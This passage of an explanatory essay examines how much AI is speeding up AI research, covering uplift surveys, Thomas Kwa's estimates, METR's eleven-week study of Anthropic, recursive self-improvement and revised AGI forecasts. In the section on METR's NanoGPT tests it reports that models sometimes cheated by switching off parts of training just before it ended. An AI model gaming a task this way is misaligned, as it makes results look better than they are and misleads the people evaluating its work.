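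A time horizon of a month on tidy software tasks by late 2027 would be only modest evidence for short timelines, because someone who expects AI to stay narrow could also predict it from the existing trend. It would be stronger evidence if models began to design evaluations that METR's researchers wanted to use, or completed most RLI projects, because those results would be much harder to reconcile with AI staying narrow. If models did neither while their software time horizons grew another tenfold, that would be evidence for longer timelines, unless AI could speed up its own development with software skills alone.

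## Does the automation of AI research say more about timelines?

AI that speeds up AI research would bring every later milestone closer, including those that today's models are far from reaching. A model that does a lawyer's job well is worth a lot to law firms, but it speeds up the arrival of the next model only through the money it earns.

Suppose AGI needs another eight years of progress at the old pace, from when AI gave researchers little help. The table shows how long AGI would take if AI raised that pace, and how long if AGI needed 40 years of progress instead.

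| What happens to the pace | Eight years of progress needed | 40 years of progress needed |
|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 8 years | 40 years |
| It doubles for one year, then falls back | 7 years | 39 years |
| It doubles and stays there | 4 years | 20 years |
| It doubles at once, then doubles again every year | 1.9 years | 3.9 years |

For AGI timelines, the size of the current speed-up in AI research matters less than whether it keeps growing. If the pace of research doubled once and stayed there, someone who expected AGI in eight years and someone who expected it in 40 would now expect it in four and 20, so they would still disagree by 16 years. If the pace doubled every year, they would disagree by only about two.

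### Code, uplift and acceleration

AI companies publish several kinds of figures about how much work AI does in their laboratories, and the most striking ones tend to be the least informative. In August 2026 Anthropic said Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code in its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Claude could write that much of the code without doing most of the programmers' work. If a programmer writes 1,000 useful lines a week and an AI adds 9,000 lines of charts and scripts that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write, the AI writes 90% of the code without helping much. For this reason, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research guessed that AI might less than double engineers' productivity even when it wrote 90% of their code.

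Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a demanding definition of uplift, which is how much AI speeds up people's work. An uplift of 4 means that Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to give it up and have every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. According to the essay, an uplift that large is very unlikely, although Anthropic's staff had reported one.

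In informal polls in October, users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, since people gave them with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster.

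METR has good reason to distrust such answers. In its early 2025 trial, open-source developers were randomly assigned to do some tasks with AI and others without. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. By early 2026, METR (2026) was having trouble repeating the experiment because developers held back the tasks they most wanted to do with AI. A trial that leaves out those tasks will underestimate the benefit.

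Respondents to a wider survey by METR (2026) gave more modest figures. They thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 a year later. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the trial. An outside estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up for research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 before the Mythos announcement, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026.

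AI-attributable acceleration, the factor by which AI's contribution speeds up overall AI progress, is the most important figure for timelines. It is usually smaller than uplift because research also needs computing power. A researcher with a capable assistant may write an experiment in an hour instead of a day, but if the experiment takes a week to run, the result arrives only slightly sooner.

Anthropic also estimated in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The figure shows Claude leading a larger share of the work, which does not mean the work went 26% faster.

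### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI. In a July 2026 note, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to work out what that implied for research. The conclusion is his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. He says Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

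Kwa starts with a standard formula from economics:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

where β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Suppose it was half, and AI doesn't help with anything else. Eight times the code then multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.83. The other half of the job, which includes thinking, reading and talking to colleagues, holds back the gain.

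This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. Kwa tried other values and found that the answer hardly changed.

| Elasticity | How much faster AI must have made coding | Share of time researchers now spend coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
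| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers should spend less time coding as it gets faster. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI had sped up coding enormously, which would also free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they should spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller speed-up would be enough to produce the same amount of code.

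Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 for ordinary software development. At that value, Kwa's equations would imply that AI has made coding roughly 270 times faster, which is very hard to believe. The two elasticities measure slightly different things, but the mismatch suggests that either AI research has milder bottlenecks than ordinary software development, or much of Anthropic's extra code has little value.

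Kwa takes the possibility of low-value code seriously. In METR's early trial, developers wrote 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4-fold. Research output then rises by a factor of 1.84 to 2.08 in a version of his model where AI helps less with the most important code. People also build things they don't need, such as a tool at METR for drawing all the dependencies between a project's tasks. Kwa's overall guess is an uplift of about 2.5.

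To get from uplift to the speed of research, he borrows a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of research = uplift^0.55 × growth in computing power^0.45

With computing power held fixed, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its speed takes an uplift of about 3.5. By the same formula, the 12-fold productivity uplift that Anthropic's staff reported would make research almost four times as fast. No other evidence from the company suggests a speed-up that large.

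### How long until AI replaces the programmers?

The AI Futures Project prefers coding uplift to revenue for forecasting the Automated Coder, its milestone for AI that could replace the leading company's programmers. The simple version of the project's August 2026 model extrapolates uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means AI isn't helping at all. It then takes

months remaining = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

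Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The benefit from AI would have to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028. The table changes one of his numbers at a time.

| Assumption | Months until the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
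| Kokotajlo's values | 21 |
| Uplift is only 1.2 now | 33 |
| Uplift is already 3 | 16 |
| The benefit doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| The benefit doubles every 8 months | 34 |
| The Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 |

The uplift needed matters surprisingly little, unlike the choice of a target time horizon. The time it takes the benefit to double matters a lot, and that estimate comes partly from the employee surveys that METR distrusts. Anthropic's staff reported that their coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the benefit doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos was unusually good for its date, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again to five months in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

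If employees always exaggerate the benefit by the same factor, the calculated doubling time is still correct. If they exaggerate more as the models become more impressive, it will be too short. The calculation is also an extrapolation, like Larsen's revenue curve, though it doesn't depend on sales. And a company could replace all its programmers and still need people to decide which experiments to run.

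### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the pace of research directly in a study of Anthropic published on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff examined Anthropic's test scores for unreleased models, its records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, its spending on AI agents and its surveys of employees. They also held about 15 interviews. Zvi's long commentary on the study, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its conclusions and describes METR's access.

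The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

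The result depends partly on models the public can't use. Anthropic had already reported a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Three of those models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express.

The trend is less clear from the public models alone. Anthropic calculated in the spring that its best models had gained about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead, but the later Opus 4.7 was only one point above it. Zvi thinks someone who saw only the public models could have argued that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace hadn't changed.

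Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists several ordinary explanations for that jump. It may have been a fluke, Anthropic may have been catching up after falling behind, or it may have trained an unusually large model. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was large. A larger model brings some future progress forward, but the company can't make the same leap in size every few months.

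METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the acceleration. More computing power still helped to improve the models, but it had also done so before October 2025, so it couldn't explain why they began to improve faster. This is some evidence against attributing the acceleration to the boom's extra spending on chips.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts the 80% estimate into an AI-attributable acceleration of about 1.7. One way to get close to this figure is to raise the overall acceleration (2) to the power of AI's share (0.8), which gives about 1.74. The table shows the results of this calculation for other values within METR's uncertainty.

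| Overall acceleration | Half of it due to AI | 80% due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 times | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |

So METR's central estimate, an acceleration of 1.7, is less than a doubling and doesn't contradict what Anthropic had been saying. In April, Anthropic wrote that it was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its pace, in a passage that Kwa quotes. In August, according to Benzinga, it said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. By September its estimate was at least 1.5, as Zvi reports. In Kwa's formula, an acceleration of 1.7 corresponds to an uplift of about 2.6, close to his own guess of 2.5.

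Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded on the day of METR's report that many of its conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against that policy.

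### Which objections survive?

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish said that publishing it would have shown other companies how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but outsiders have no way to check the 80% figure, which matters more than any other for AI-attributable acceleration. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to interpret the evidence. According to Zvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which is some reassurance that it wasn't looking for this result.

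The baseline is also open to doubt, as METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If its normal rate was 25% higher than METR measured, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.5, and AI's part of it from 1.7 to 1.4. The acceleration would also be overstated if, as Todd suggests, Anthropic was catching up. That would help explain why the leading scores on Epoch AI's public index kept rising at roughly the same speed in 2026. If AI were speeding up research this much at every leading company, those scores should have risen faster too, unless the companies were not releasing their best models. Anthropic was holding models back to some extent, and METR could see them.

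Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which human researchers developed. These models appeared in September 2024, so METR's baseline already includes part of the speed-up they caused. But another new method of that kind could explain some of the progress after October 2025, and outsiders can't check how METR ruled that out.

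The most serious objection for AGI timelines is that the AECI combines tests whose answers are easy to check. Anthropic's models might be improving twice as fast on these tests while making little extra progress on work that needs judgement, such as the evaluation designs that METR's staff found useless.

Ramez Naam's finding that models reliably handle only short tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google supports this objection. It doesn't refute METR's study, because he looked at different companies and asked how well agents complete tasks alone. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and an assistant that fails half the time can still save a lot of work if checking its answers is quick. But his figures make it hard to argue that AI is close to running the whole process.

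METR claims to have excluded only one ordinary explanation with confidence, which is compute scaling. A low baseline could mean that the acceleration was smaller than measured, but the baseline would have to be very low for there to have been no acceleration. The doubts about easily checked tasks are harder to answer, because even a perfectly accurate AECI wouldn't show how fast Anthropic was improving at other tasks. METR may also have underestimated the acceleration, since further automation could raise the pace again.

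### Can the speed-up sustain itself?

As AI improves, it can do more research, which improves AI further. But new ideas may get harder to find. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which effect is stronger.

Suppose AI does all the research, and the AI researchers take a year to make themselves twice as productive. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes nine months, because they now work twice as fast. The third takes less than seven months, and the doublings keep getting shorter until the researchers reach some other limit. But if each doubling needs 2.5 times as much research, the second takes 15 months, the third almost 19, and later ones take even longer.

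Limited computing power makes the first outcome harder to reach. In the formula that Kwa borrows, doubling researchers' productivity without adding computers makes research only 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. The second doubling in the favourable example would then take a little over 12 months instead of nine, and progress would slow slightly. Small changes in these assumptions therefore determine whether progress keeps accelerating or fades.

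In practice, companies keep adding computers. Kwa notes that computing power has been tripling every year, which by itself would make research about 1.6 times as fast each year. Progress could therefore keep speeding up for some time even if the feedback from AI researchers alone were too weak to sustain the acceleration.

Economists have begun to study the question in more detail. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, listed in METR's *Notes*, introduces a July 2026 paper on whether the feedback could be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. METR's study of Anthropic measured a rise in pace, which fits either strong or weak feedback. A one-off doubling of the pace from better assistants could look the same for a year as the start of much faster progress.

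METR saw no major shortage of algorithmic ideas, computing power or data that would stop Anthropic's models from improving over the next 12 months. METR isn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the 11 weeks as it received more information. Anthropic redacted much of that analysis too.

Agents that work alone have contributed much less in public. METR tested several on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, the agents were worth using only until spending reached the low thousands of dollars, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort. GPT-5.5 found one clever optimisation, but most of the other improvements were small adjustments to settings, and the models sometimes cheated by switching off parts of the training just before it ended.

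The NanoGPT experiment didn't include newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may already be out of date. But its results match the account of Anthropic's staff, who told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people. METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role, but a substantial speedup needn't depend on that. In its earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it automated all of it.

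### Two forecasts three months apart

In August 2026, when Anthropic's reported run rate had grown about sevenfold since the start of the year, the AI Futures Project's forecasters shortened their timelines only slightly. They estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the speed in their *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo, whose timelines were the shortest, gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

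On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. METR's report was the largest of many influences on their views. They estimated that AI was already speeding up research as much as the *AI 2027* scenario depicts for five months later.

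They made several separate calculations. Some of these concern research taste, which means skill at choosing which experiments to run and ideas to pursue.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
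| Extend the uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Run the full model, assuming a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These methods agree fairly well, but most of them rely on information about the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Agreement between his three methods also gave Kokotajlo some confidence in August, but he changed his forecast substantially within three months.

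The February 2027 date comes from running the full model many times with different assumptions, then keeping only the runs where AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, fewer than 4% of the runs had reached that level. The remaining runs have extreme assumptions, and many of them lead to very fast progress afterwards. When the forecasters also assumed a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the date moved later.

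Filtering the runs this way treats the 1.7 as a fact. Suppose instead, using invented numbers, that METR had a 60% chance of reporting what it did if the acceleration was real and a 10% chance if it wasn't, perhaps because of the baseline. Someone who had given the acceleration a 4% chance would then raise it to 20%, and someone who had given it 20% would raise it to 60%. The same report can therefore justify very different forecasts, depending on what the forecaster thought beforehand.

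The forecasters' initial estimates may have been too low. Zvi argues that people who found the report surprising had already made a mistake, because the AI companies had been describing this acceleration for months. Lifland and colleagues agree that something was wrong with their model, but they couldn't firmly conclude what. They also published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

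Their change of view shows what evidence persuaded experienced forecasters, but not that they are right. The same project lengthened its timelines in 2025 when progress fell behind its scenario. Forecasters who respond to evidence should sometimes shorten their timelines and sometimes lengthen them, but a large change after a single report about one company could easily reverse if Anthropic's next few models fell back to the old trend.

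Dwarkesh Patel also moved to much shorter timelines in November because of AI's growing role in its own development, whereas record revenue hadn't changed his mind in August. His forecast still depends on progress from excellent AI researchers to expertise in every field, and Karthik Tadepalli doubts that this step would be quick.

The AI Futures Project's forecast should be easier to test than most because 2027 is close, but it assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Anthropic's chief executive has called for the leading companies to do that, and the Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call. If 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, it may be hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong or the companies slowed down.
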